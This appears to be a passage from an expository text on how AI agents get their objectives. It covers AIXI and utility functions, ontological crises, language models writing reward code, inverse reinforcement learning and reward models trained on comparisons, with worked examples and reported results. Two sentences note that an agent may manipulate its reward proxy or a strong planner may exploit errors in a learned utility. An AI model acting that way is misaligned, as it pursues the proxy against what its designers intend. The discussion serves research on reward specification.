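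The rules of chess defined winning for IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, as they did for AlphaZero, and also determined which positions could occur. Deep Blue judged unfinished games with a hand-written formula that counted the pieces and other features of the position. If its programmers gave a feature too much weight, the machine would lose games, and they would know the weight was wrong without having to decide for themselves what winning meant.

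Hutter (2003) writes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but it would not do the same for driving a car, because even defining the driving problem is a challenge.

Tidying a house, like driving, is hard to capture in an objective written by hand. If a robot loses 1 point for each object on the floor, it could throw everything away. If the designer adds a penalty of 10 for throwing an object away, the robot keeps the empty pizza boxes. The designer now needs a formula that separates rubbish from belongings, but a torn envelope may have a phone number on it. The formula must also allow for objects that belong on the floor for a while, such as a half-finished jigsaw. No rule book defines when the house is tidy, and two people who live there may disagree.

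Each revision to a hand-written objective deals with a case the designer has seen or imagined. A robot with general intelligence would also work in homes and on tasks the designer had never thought about. It could learn about them, but its objective would stay as the designer left it. This is the main reason for thinking that hand-written objectives limit general intelligence.

### AIXI, which can learn everything except what to want

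Hutter's theoretical agent, AIXI, shows how much of the problem would remain if learning and planning were perfect. At each step AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward. It starts by considering every computable environment, meaning every one that some computer program could simulate. It gives each a prior weight of

2^(−K)

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. An environment with a program 10 bits shorter than another's therefore gets 1,024 times the weight. AIXI updates these weights by Bayes' rule and takes the action with the largest expected sum of future rewards. No computer could run it, as Hutter acknowledges, because the calculation never finishes. He also describes a version with limits on running time and program length, though its computing time doubles with each extra bit of program length.

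AIXI doesn't need a formula for the reward, because it can learn from experience what earns it. But the reward has to come from outside the agent. Hutter explains that humans will eventually be the agent's environment, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". A householder could press a button whenever a robot running AIXI did well, but would then have to judge every outcome. If nobody pressed the button, the robot could learn to predict everything about the house without having any reason to tidy it.

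Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, extend AIXI so that it can pursue goals other than maximizing a sum of rewards. The extended agent chooses the policy with the greatest expected value of a utility function u, defined on whole histories of actions and observations. This lets a user specify a goal directly and removes the need for the button, but the user still has to supply u, because the agent's definition includes no procedure for finding it.

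The extension also requires some decisions that are easy to overlook. For example, Wyeth and Hutter require u to be continuous, which means that a history's utility can be approximated as closely as one likes from a long enough initial part of it. To show why, they describe an agent that can collect only one reward, worth 1 − 1/t if collected at step t. Collecting at step 10 gives 0.9 and collecting at step 100 gives 0.99. Collecting later is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing, so there is no best policy.

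Another decision concerns histories that stop. Some of the programs that AIXI considers make predictions for a while and then produce no more. One can treat this as the agent's death, and the user must then say how good it is to die at each point. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with two actions. The safe action always pays 1. The risky one pays 2 but has an even chance of ending everything before the payment arrives. Payments at successive steps count for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If nothing is gained after death, always taking the risk is worth

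2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3

so the agent should play safe.

Wyeth and Hutter also propose treating the missing predictions as ignorance, with the agent assuming the worst that could follow. All payments in this example are at least 1, so the worst continuation still pays 1 at every step. With the same programs and payments as before, this adds another 2/3 to the value of the risky policy, bringing it to 4/3, which is now higher than the value of playing safe. Wyeth and Hutter say they know of no strong argument that missing predictions tend to coincide with a chance of death, so the choice between the two readings remains open.

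### What a built-in utility function would have to recognise

The extended AIXI model relies on a built-in function, sometimes called a utility oracle, that gives the value of any future the agent considers. People may be unable to write such a function for a complicated goal in the real world. The first difficulty is deciding what the function should take as its input.

If the designer defines utility on what the robot currently observes, a function that penalises visible clutter will give its highest score when the robot faces a blank wall. If the robot tidies the kitchen and then goes upstairs, the state of the kitchen no longer affects the score. A new camera can also break the function, because the same room now produces different camera readings.

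Wyeth and Hutter's utility function avoids part of this problem. It takes in the whole history, so it can assign value to a kitchen the robot saw an hour ago. But the function has to compute, from a long stream of camera images, what has probably happened in every room since. The designer would have to write a theory of how kitchens, children and cats behave into the utility function, even though the robot already has to learn one to plan.

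It seems more sensible to define utility on the robot's internal state, its own estimate of how things are, which can include a jigsaw in a room the robot has left. But the designer must then know which parts of the internal state represent the jigsaw, which is easy if the designer wrote the robot's concepts but hard if the robot learned them. It may be impossible to know in advance for a machine that will come to understand the world better than its designer. And if further learning reorganises those concepts, a fixed utility function will keep reading the old memory locations and return meaningless values.

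One can instead write the utility function in terms of human concepts and have the program learn how its internal states correspond to them. The objective the program pursues then depends heavily on this correspondence, which it can learn incorrectly.

A designer can write a utility function by hand if the concepts it uses stay fixed, as they do in chess. For an agent that keeps learning about an open-ended world, the argument suggests, but does not prove, that the utility function has to be learned too. A learned function could grow along with the agent's other knowledge, and people could correct it with new examples. It would also contain errors, which a strong planner may exploit.

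*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that no single utility function can represent the values of living things, because they distinguish good from bad with many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. This claim is too strong for a creature whose choices are consistent, since the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that some utility function, however complicated, represents those choices. The claim could still be right about people whose choices are inconsistent. Even when the function exists, it may be too complicated, or depend too much on unspoken habit, for a programmer to write down.

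### When the agent's concepts change

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies what to do when a program replaces the concepts in which someone has stated its goal. He calls a program's model of what exists its ontology. In one of his examples, a program has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, and its designer has defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The program then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all. Its old goal no longer tells it which states to prefer.

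AIXI doesn't have this problem, because its reward input has the same form whatever the agent believes about physics. De Blanc argues that this is unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and the reward is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may try to manipulate.

He proposes a way to translate the goal and tests it on a corridor. A program believes the corridor has four places in a row. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five places.

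The translation assigns each place in the new model a set of probabilities over places in the old one, and a second translation works in the opposite direction. To judge a pair of translations, de Blanc's program converts a place from one model to the other, uses that other model to predict the effect of a move, and converts the result back. It compares this result with the original model's direct prediction, and also compares the two models' predictions of the sensor readings. It searches for the pair with the smallest total disagreement.

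In the best of ten runs, the ends of the new corridor corresponded to the ends of the old one, and the second and fourth places corresponded to the old second and third. The new middle place was split almost evenly, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496 for the old second and third places. The utility of a new place s′ is then

U′(s′) = Σ φ(s | s′) U(s)

where φ(s | s′) is the probability that the translation gives to the old place s. This makes the right end worth 1 and everything else 0, which is what one would hope.

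The corridor is a favourable case because the sensors identify the right end in both models. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same formula would have made the new second place worth 1 and the new middle place about 0.5. That may be reasonable, but nothing in the program's evidence about the corridor could confirm it. Translating back and forth also loses information where the sensors don't distinguish places. If the program converts the new middle place to the old model and back, it recovers the middle place with a probability of only 0.276.

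De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It requires a finite number of states and unchanged sensors and motors, and it would take too much computation for a large model. Hutter's and de Blanc's approaches therefore leave designers to choose between tying the goal to an input that never changes its form, which is only a proxy, and tying it to things in the world, which requires some way to keep track of them as the agent's understanding changes.

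### Can competence come before the goal?

These difficulties don't show that a program needs the right utility function before it can become intelligent. Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average success over all computable environments and reward functions, with more weight for simpler ones. In symbols, the score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

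where μ is an environment together with its reward, K(μ) is the length of its shortest program, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect there.

Suppose there are two equally weighted tasks, each with a left lever, a right lever and ten pulls. In the first task, the left lever gives a reward of 1 per pull, and in the second, the right lever does. An agent that always pulls the left lever earns 10 in the first task and 0 in the second, for an average of 5. An agent that starts with the left lever and switches if it earns nothing gets 10 and 9, for an average of 9.5. The second agent is more intelligent by this measure, and it has no lasting preference for either lever.

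*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition. The paper acknowledges the objection that an average over all computable worlds may not be the right measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. The measure still shows that one can define general intelligence without choosing a goal. But each task in the average comes with a reward, and the second agent can tell when to switch levers only from the rewards it receives. Someone who puts the agent to work in a house still has to decide what will count as a reward.

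A further reply is that a program can acquire most of its competence from a generic loss function before anyone gives it a particular task. Developers of large language models first train them to predict the next piece of text. The usual loss is

−log₂ p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that actually came next. If p is 0.5 the loss is 1, and if p is 0.25 the loss is 2. A person wrote this formula too, but it is the same for cookery and contract law, and it doesn't depend on anyone's view of what makes a house tidy.

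Genewein and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect such training to produce much of what a general agent needs. Predicting a very wide range of data well requires finding the patterns in it, and they think large-scale pretraining approximates, with limited resources, the ideal predictor inside AIXI. That predictor could in principle do much of AIXI's work, and adding planning would then produce a general agent. They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive", and mention that current models have weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning.

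If this reply is right, hand-written losses don't limit how much a program can know, though they may still limit what it can do with that knowledge. A good predictor can estimate how a cleaner or a burglar would go through a house, but a planner that uses those predictions needs some way to rank the results. If the program instead just continues a text, whoever wrote the prompt and chose the training data has influenced whether it imitates the cleaner or the burglar.

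Some tasks also have a built-in score. A proof checker such as Lean accepts or rejects a formal proof regardless of anyone's preferences. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI's systems produced in one batch, many of them formalised in Lean. In areas like this, a program can practise on a huge number of problems, and the designer doesn't have to make trade-offs.

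With a proof checker, a person still has to decide which theorems are worth proving and whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For software, a person has to write the tests or decide what they should cover. For housework, the only check is the judgment of the people who live in the home.

### Language models that write reward code

*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do most of the work a designer usually does in writing a reward function. The model receives a description of a robot task and the part of the simulator's code that lists what the robot can observe. It writes a reward function in Python, and a separate learning program trains the robot on it. The model then receives the robot's task score and a record of how each term in the reward changed during training, and it writes another version.

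RF-Agent stores all the versions in a branching tree. It chooses which one to develop next by balancing high scores against seldom-explored branches, and it also considers the model's estimate of how promising each reward is. The model can then add or remove terms, change the weights, combine terms from several successful rewards, reason from the history of a branch, or try something different. In a task where two robot hands swing a cup, the search added a term for the distance to the handles, then one for steadier rotation, then one for steadier movement.

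Gao and colleagues tested this on 17 simulated tasks. For seven of them, they report an average score on a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on the task score and 1 is the result of training on a reward that the benchmark's researchers wrote. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the designer, RF-Agent averaged 2.68. Eureka, an earlier method that keeps only the best reward from each round, averaged 2.00.

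Most of RF-Agent's lead over the human designers comes from one task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. Direct training scored 0.04 on this task, the human reward 0.11 and RF-Agent 0.79, so RF-Agent's normalised score is (0.79 − 0.04)/(0.11 − 0.04) = 10.7. Without that task, its average normalised score is about 1.34, which is still better than the human rewards. RF-Agent scored higher than the human rewards on all seven tasks.

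*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) improved on this by having the language model play three roles, which are proposing unusual rewards, making cautious repairs, and combining successful rewards. It keeps the five best rewards found so far in a pool. On six tasks of the same kind, with Qwen3-Max as the designer for every method, R2E averaged 2.49 and RF-Agent 2.15. The cabinet task again has a large effect, and without it the averages are about 1.36 and 1.26.

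In both projects, people still supplied the task score. For the cabinet, it is 1 if the door has opened beyond 0.39 and 0 otherwise. For a four-legged robot that has to run, it is the distance gained since the last step. The language model searches for a reward that makes it easier for the robot to learn to achieve such a score. This helps because a robot that moves at random may almost never open the cabinet, and so gets very little to learn from. But the search accepts or rejects every reward by its result on the supplied score, so if opening the door also damaged the hinges, the damage would not affect which reward was chosen.

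The process also needs a simulator in which failures do little harm. Gao and colleagues allowed up to 80 candidate rewards for each of the seven tasks and up to 512 for each of the ten harder ones, and every candidate required its own training run.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues study what happens without those training runs. In their September 2026 paper, they hide a reward function, describe it in words, and test whether Google's Gemini 3 can write a matching one. Their three simulations cover the epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes, and self-driving cars on a motorway. Each has two hidden rewards, usually one with more complicated trade-offs than the other.

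To measure the match, they rank 500 recorded runs of the simulation by the hidden reward and by the new one, and calculate the correlation between the rankings. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. Leaving aside ties, a correlation of 0.21 means that the two rewards put about 60% of pairs of runs in the same order, and 0.84 means 92%.

Detailed descriptions of the goal often didn't help. For the more complicated insulin reward, prompting gave an average correlation of 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with one that a careful person might write, and 0.21 with a very specific one, which another language model wrote after reading the hidden formula. Each average comes from three attempts and the standard errors are 0.17 to 0.29, so these results don't show a reliable difference.

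Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead propose Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification (EARS). Two language models, playing a stakeholder and a facilitator, discuss what might matter in the task and agree on a few measurable features, such as the number of critical cases and the strictness of the rules. They also guess the range each feature could take. EARS then generates pairs of outcomes within those ranges and asks which outcome in each pair is better.

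Suppose someone compares two imagined epidemics, and the first has 2 units less critical illness than the second but 30 units more lockdown. If they prefer the first, a unit of illness must weigh at least 15 times as much as a unit of lockdown. If they switch to the second when the extra lockdown is 50 units, a unit of illness must weigh at most 25 times as much. EARS narrows down the weights further by choosing pairs whose ranking depends on which of the remaining possible weights are right. The epidemics in each pair differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare.

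The table gives the correlations when both methods used the same very specific description. In EARS, a language model read the description and answered the comparisons.

| Hidden reward | Prompting for the reward | EARS |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin: health risk and dose | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Epidemic: illness, strictness and stability | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Traffic: speed, spacing and smoothness | 0.17 | 0.20 |
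| Traffic: average speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

For the epidemic formula with the extra political penalty, prompting also failed to produce a well-matched reward, and EARS reached only 0.32. Prompting worked perfectly for average speed, which is a single term with no weights to choose.

The description of the complicated insulin reward mentions a "non-linear transformation" of blood glucose and a target range, but not that the penalty vanishes at about 139 milligrams per decilitre. Missing details can't be the whole explanation, however, since EARS got 0.84 from the same text. The language model seems to have been better at using the description to compare outcomes than at turning it into a formula in a single attempt. But with the more realistic description, EARS did worse than prompting on the complicated traffic reward.

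Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tested EARS with comparisons that came from the hidden reward itself. The hidden reward can't score imagined outcomes directly, so they first fitted a version that could, using the same 500 runs on which they later tested EARS. This makes the results weaker evidence than they appear. The experiments with written descriptions don't have this problem.

No people answered the comparisons in these experiments, and nobody trained a program on the rewards EARS produced. It is therefore unknown whether a doctor could give sensible answers about imagined patients, some of whom may be physically impossible, or how an insulin pump trained on these rewards would behave. In ordinary use, a person would also have to write the description without a hidden formula to consult, and there would be no correct ranking to check the reward against.

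## Inferring a utility function from behaviour and comparisons

A program can also infer what people value from what they do. If someone regularly takes the longer road home past a bakery, they probably like something about the bakery. Inverse reinforcement learning makes this kind of inference by calculating which reward functions would explain a person's behaviour. Developers of language models more often use comparisons. They ask people to pick the better of two answers to a question, then train a reward model to predict those picks.

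Inferring a utility function from behaviour or comparisons requires an assumption about how people's values lead to their choices. The designer has to supply this assumption, because it can't be learned from behaviour alone, however much is observed.

### From actions to rewards

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) call this assumption a behavioural model. Most methods use one of three such models.

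The strictest assumption is that people always act optimally. Early methods searched for the reward function under which the observed behaviour scored higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. But people make mistakes, and under this assumption even a single mistake counts as evidence against what the person really wants.

Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes. It gives every action some probability, and better actions a higher one:

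P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

Here s is the situation, a is the action and R is a candidate reward function. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards, if R is what the person cares about. The sum runs over all available actions a′, and β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the better ones. In the two-room building from earlier, going west was worth 0.9 and going east 0, so a person goes west 71% of the time if β = 1 and 99% of the time if β = 5.

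In the Bayesian version, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, the program starts with a prior over reward functions and updates it on each action it sees:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) Π P(a | s, R)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and Π is a product over the observed actions. This is the same Bayes' rule that the engineer applied to the weather, with a reward function in place of the unknown state. It takes a lot of computation because the program has to solve a planning problem to get Q for every candidate R. The program can try every candidate if there are only a few, but otherwise it draws samples from the posterior or searches for the most probable R.

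In the third model, maximum causal entropy, people maximise their reward plus a bonus, with weight α, for keeping their choices unpredictable. Suppose a left door leads to a room with two exits that each give a reward of 1, and a right door leads to a room with only one such exit. With no discounting and β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person takes each door half the time, since both lead to a reward of 1. With α = 1, a person in the maximum-entropy model goes left two-thirds of the time, because the left room leaves more good options open. If someone goes left two-thirds of the time, the Boltzmann model therefore implies that the left door is worth about 0.69 more to them, while the maximum-entropy model implies that the two doors are worth the same to them.

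The designer chooses which of these models to use, the prior, β or α, the discount factor, and the list of situations and actions the program will distinguish.

### From comparisons to a reward model

With comparisons, the program doesn't have to work out what the person was planning, since the person judges finished pieces of behaviour. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes the usual recipe. For each prompt x there are two answers, and someone marks the better one as chosen and the other as rejected. A neural network gives each answer a score r(x, y), and the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns the scores into a probability:

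P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β = 1. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded picks as probable as possible, which means minimising

−log [1 / (1 + exp(−d))]

where d is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. If d = 2, the model gave the actual pick a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If d = −2, the probability was 0.12 and the loss is 2.13. The push on d at each training step is 1 minus that probability, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 2 has about seven times the effect of one that it ranks correctly by 2.

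If two out of three raters prefer the same answer, the best-fitting gap between the two answers' scores is log 2, or about 0.69. If all three prefer it, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so designers have to stop training early or penalise large scores. The loss also depends only on gaps between answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to both answers' scores doesn't change it, so we can't learn from these comparisons whether a good poem is better than a good recipe.

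The designer decides which prompts to use, where the answers come from, who judges them and whose judgements to combine. The judge can be a person, another language model or an automatic check. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. A single reward model fitted to all of them gives short answers an advantage of log 1.5, or about 0.41, which is a mild preference for brevity that none of the raters has.

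### Three choices, explained in two ways

Suppose a person chooses between tea and coffee three times, picking tea the first two times and coffee the third. We start by considering it equally likely that the person values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, or the reverse. Under either hypothesis, the person picks each drink with probability proportional to the exponential of its value.

If the person values A, they pick it with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731 and pick B with probability 0.269. The three choices then have a probability of 0.731 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 0.144. If they value B, the probability is 0.269 × 0.269 × 0.731 = 0.053. The posterior probability that they value A is therefore

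0.144 / (0.144 + 0.053) = 0.73

Suppose instead that we model the person as choosing against their values, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of minus the value. Someone who values A then picks it with probability 0.269. The two likelihoods swap, so the posterior probability that the person values A is 0.27.

More choices make this worse. If the person picks A 73 times out of 100, we become almost certain that they value A if we assume the ordinary model, and almost certain that they value B if we assume the perverse one. Both models predict every choice equally well, so we can't use the choices to decide between them.

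### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a general preference for simple explanations does not rule out the perverse model, even though that model seems far-fetched.

They split a person into a reward function and a planner, which is any function that turns a reward function into a policy (a rule for what to do in each situation). They assume an observer already knows the person's whole policy and exactly how the environment works, so further observation would add nothing. The policies are deterministic, unlike the choices between tea and coffee, but the ambiguity has the same form. A planner and a reward function together fit the person if the planner turns that reward function into the observed policy.

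Without further assumptions, every reward function fits the observed behaviour, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and returns the observed policy. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result by Everitt and colleagues that whatever a machine designed to help does, there is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

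Simplicity usually rescues learning from results like this. The measure here is the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward together, as in AIXI's prior. Consider a woman who forgets her umbrella whenever she is late, and gets soaked. The sensible explanation is that she wants to stay dry and forgets things when she hurries. But there are at least three others:

- She wants nothing, and her behaviour is pure habit.
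- She wants to do exactly what she does, including getting soaked, and plans perfectly.
- She wants the opposite of everything she does, and always picks the worst option.

One can write each of these explanations by adding a few lines of code to a complete description of her behaviour. Every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these three. A machine that accepted the first would have no reason to help her. If it accepted the second, it would let her get wet, and if it accepted the third, it would try to stop her from doing anything she normally does.

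If we reverse the sign of her reward function and have the planner reverse it back, we get the same behaviour from the opposite values. This explanation takes a few more bits to describe than the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language that can express such operations briefly. They need this condition because one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. They count two explanations as comparably simple if their lengths differ by at most a small constant, so a prior like AIXI's might still favour the sensible explanation over its mirror image by a modest factor. But since both predict the same behaviour, no observation could confirm or correct that factor.

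They also conjecture, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the three odd ones, in which case a simplicity prior would favour the odd ones. They point to how detailed human biases are. In some experiments, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. But that detail is part of the behaviour, so every explanation has to include it. The conjecture depends instead on how much extra information it takes to separate the mistakes from the wishes. Their evidence that it takes a lot is that people disagree about what is rational. When Slovic and Tversky asked about the Allais paradox, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. This suggests that no short formula captures our judgements about rationality, but someone might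 still find one.

### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People constantly work out what others want and where they have made mistakes, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and they hope that a few of them and enough data would let a machine infer the rest.

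One such assumption goes a long way with the tea drinker. Suppose we are 99% sure that people tend to choose what they value, and give the perverse model the other 1%. After A, A and B, the probability that the person values A is

0.99 × 0.731 + 0.01 × 0.269 = 0.73

which is almost the same as if we had ruled out the perverse model entirely. With more choices in a similar proportion, the probability rises towards 0.99 and stops there. The remaining 1% is our initial doubt about the model, and the choices don't affect it. Asking the person which drink they prefer wouldn't help without another assumption, because answering is also an action, and someone who always acted against their values would give the wrong answer.

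I think most readers would accept a 1% doubt, or a much smaller one. The umbrella case is harder, because the assumption that people mostly choose what they value doesn't tell us whether a woman who gets soaked twice a month has made a mistake or enjoys the rain. To tell the difference, a machine needs to know which mistakes people make and how often. Evans and colleagues gave a program a list of specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and had it infer a person's biases and preferences together. Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how people turn preferences into choices and, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties. So modest assumptions may well be enough for simple choices, but nobody has yet shown which ones would be enough for people in general.

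### What each kind of data can distinguish

Even with the right behavioural model and unlimited data, several reward functions may fit equally well. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out exactly which ones for most of the common kinds of data. They group together reward functions that would produce identical data, so the data can identify the group but not which function in it is the right one. This ambiguity is harmless if every function in the group leads to the same result in the task at hand.

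For example, in the two-room building, the original reward is 1 for leaving by the west exit, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the person instead gets 0.9 for entering the west room and nothing for leaving it. Going west from the hall is worth 0.9 either way, so a program can't infer from the person's behaviour whether they like the room or the exit. A program that only has to act well in that building can use either reward.

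This change is called potential shaping. One picks any number Φ(s) for each situation (zero where the episode ends), and replaces the reward for a step from s to s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 1 for the west room and 0 elsewhere. Over a full sequence of events, the added terms cancel except the one for the starting point, which no action can affect.

Skalse and colleagues show that if an action has several possible outcomes, one can also move reward from one outcome to another without changing the behaviour, as long as the action's average reward stays the same.

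The table summarises their results for unlimited data, leaving aside rewards for steps that never occur. The noisy comparisons follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β.

| Data | What stays ambiguous | Enough to find the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour, showing every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Yes |
| Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy behaviour | Potential shaping, and moving reward between outcomes | Yes |
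| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of events | Potential shaping with one value for all starting points | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments, down to single steps | Nothing | Yes |
| Comparisons without any errors | At least the unit, and sometimes the sizes of the gaps | Not always |

Raters who make errors reveal more about their utilities than raters who don't, because how often they err depends on the size of the utility gap between the options. Suppose a person ranks 9 above 4 and 4 above 1 every time. As the earlier table of gambles showed, that ranking doesn't determine whether the person would prefer a sure 4 or an even chance of 1 or 9. But if choices are noisy, with β = 1, a person with logarithmic utility picks 9 over 4 only 69% of the time, while a person whose utility equals the amount picks it 99% of the time.

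This works only if the errors follow the Boltzmann formula. If a rater presses the wrong button one time in ten regardless of the options, the errors don't show how far apart the options' utilities are. Real raters also judge each pair only once or a few times, while the theorems assume unlimited data.

### When the environment changes

Ambiguity that was harmless in one environment can matter in another. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid on which a person can move up, down, left or right. The floor is slippery, so someone who tries to go right is equally likely to end up directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. The other directions work the same way.

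Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any of the three moves to the right and −1 for any of the three to the left. Another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed on the left. Both give 0 for moving straight up or down. On the slippery floor, someone trying to go right is equally likely to make any of the three rightward moves, so the second function gives an average of (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1, the same as the first. The averages for the other directions also match, so nobody could tell the two functions apart by watching someone on this floor. If the floor dries and every move goes where the person intends, the first function favours going right and the second favours going left.

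Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose that entering the east room of the building gives a reward of 0.8. With γ = 0.9, going west is worth 0.9, so the person goes west. Going west is also worth 0.9 if the reward is −90 for entering the west room and 101 for leaving it, since −90 + 0.9 × 101 = 0.9. If γ falls to 0.89, going west is worth 0.89 under the original reward and is still the best choice, but under the second reward it is worth only −90 + 0.89 × 101 = −0.11, so going east is best.

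Skalse and Abate prove that this can happen however small the change is. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1, the largest distance possible. If the environment's behaviour changes at all, then for each of the three standard behavioural models, two reward functions can both fit the data perfectly and yet be at a distance of 1 from each other in the new environment. The true reward function can't be close to both, so a program may infer one that is about 0.5 or more away from the true one. The same is true if the discount factor changes, except in environments where actions make no difference.

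These are worst cases. Few people would take a reward of −90 followed by one of 101 as the natural explanation for someone walking into a room, and a program with a prior against extreme rewards would avoid it. The result about slippery floors also depends on letting the reward vary with where a step leads. If the reward can depend only on the situation and the action, the two functions on the grid become the same function. That restriction is strong, because people often care about where they end up. A more practical remedy is to collect data in several environments, because a reward function that fits by accident in one may not fit in another. Combining different kinds of data also helps when each rules out reward functions that the other allows, although Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds have similar gaps within a single environment.

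### When the model of the human is wrong

No behavioural model is exactly right, so it matters how much error each can tolerate. The assumption of optimal behaviour tolerates none. If the program only needs to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model can be wrong in any way that leaves every action possible and the best action the most frequent one in each situation. With the tea drinker, β = 2 would give a probability of 0.88 that they value A and β = 0.5 would give 0.62, so A is the favourite in both cases. The perverse model breaks that condition because it makes the worst action the most frequent.

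If the program must rank all policies correctly, Boltzmann rationality is robust only to a wrong β, and maximum entropy only to a wrong α. None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong description of the environment. Even a tiny mistake in either can put the inferred reward function about 0.5 away from the true one, a distance Skalse and Abate consider very large.

They also prove that no continuous behavioural model is safe against small errors in the observed behaviour, because someone with faint preferences behaves almost the same as someone with the opposite faint preferences. This result seems less worrying than the results on discounting, because a designer can often assume that the person cares about the outcome.

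Discounting is where the standard models are known to be wrong about people. They assume that each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor, but psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. In that model, a reward t steps away has a weight of, for example, 1/(1 + t). Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership for −1, then exercise for −16, then enjoy the benefits for 30. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

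−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so the person buys. Once they are a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home. A program that assumes constant discounting would see someone repeatedly pay for a membership and leave. If it treats this as sensible behaviour, it has to conclude that the person enjoys buying memberships, or enjoys going home more after buying one.

Giving the program the right discounting rule avoids that mistake, but the person's choices may still not show how an option's value is spread over time. Suppose a person's choices show that an evening out is worth 0.5 to them, and that they give tomorrow half the weight of today. The evening might bring 2 in pleasure tonight and −3 in a hangover tomorrow, which comes to 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. It might also be neutral tonight and bring 1 tomorrow through a new friendship. A more patient adviser, who gives tomorrow a weight of 0.9,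 would value the evening at −0.7 if it led to the hangover and 0.9 if it led to the friendship. Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in nearly every environment where episodes eventually end, even with unlimited data. Someone also has to decide whether the adviser should be more patient than the person it advises.

### How well reward models predict human judgements

Researchers usually test a reward model on pairs of answers not used in its training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines a model's accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score, with half credit for ties, so random guessing gives 50% on average.

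*DualEval* (2026) compares two reward models on pairs of answers for which a person picked a clear winner. One model belongs to the paper's team and the other is public.

| Questions | Pairs | Team's own model | Public model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Generic | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Over all 891 pairs, that comes to about 75% and 62%. The public model's result on the 195 coding pairs is barely distinguishable from guessing, because the margin of error is about 7 percentage points. The test leaves out ties, which probably makes it easier than predicting judgements in general.

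*TrustRoboReward* (2026) compares reward models for robots with detailed human ratings on 1,000 randomly chosen test cases, using a rank correlation where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. All the models tested agreed better with people when they compared attempts in pairs than when they scored them one at a time. The correlation rose from 0.42 to 0.55 for the paper's own model, which has 4 billion parameters, and from 0.38 to 0.49 for an earlier model, RoboReward.

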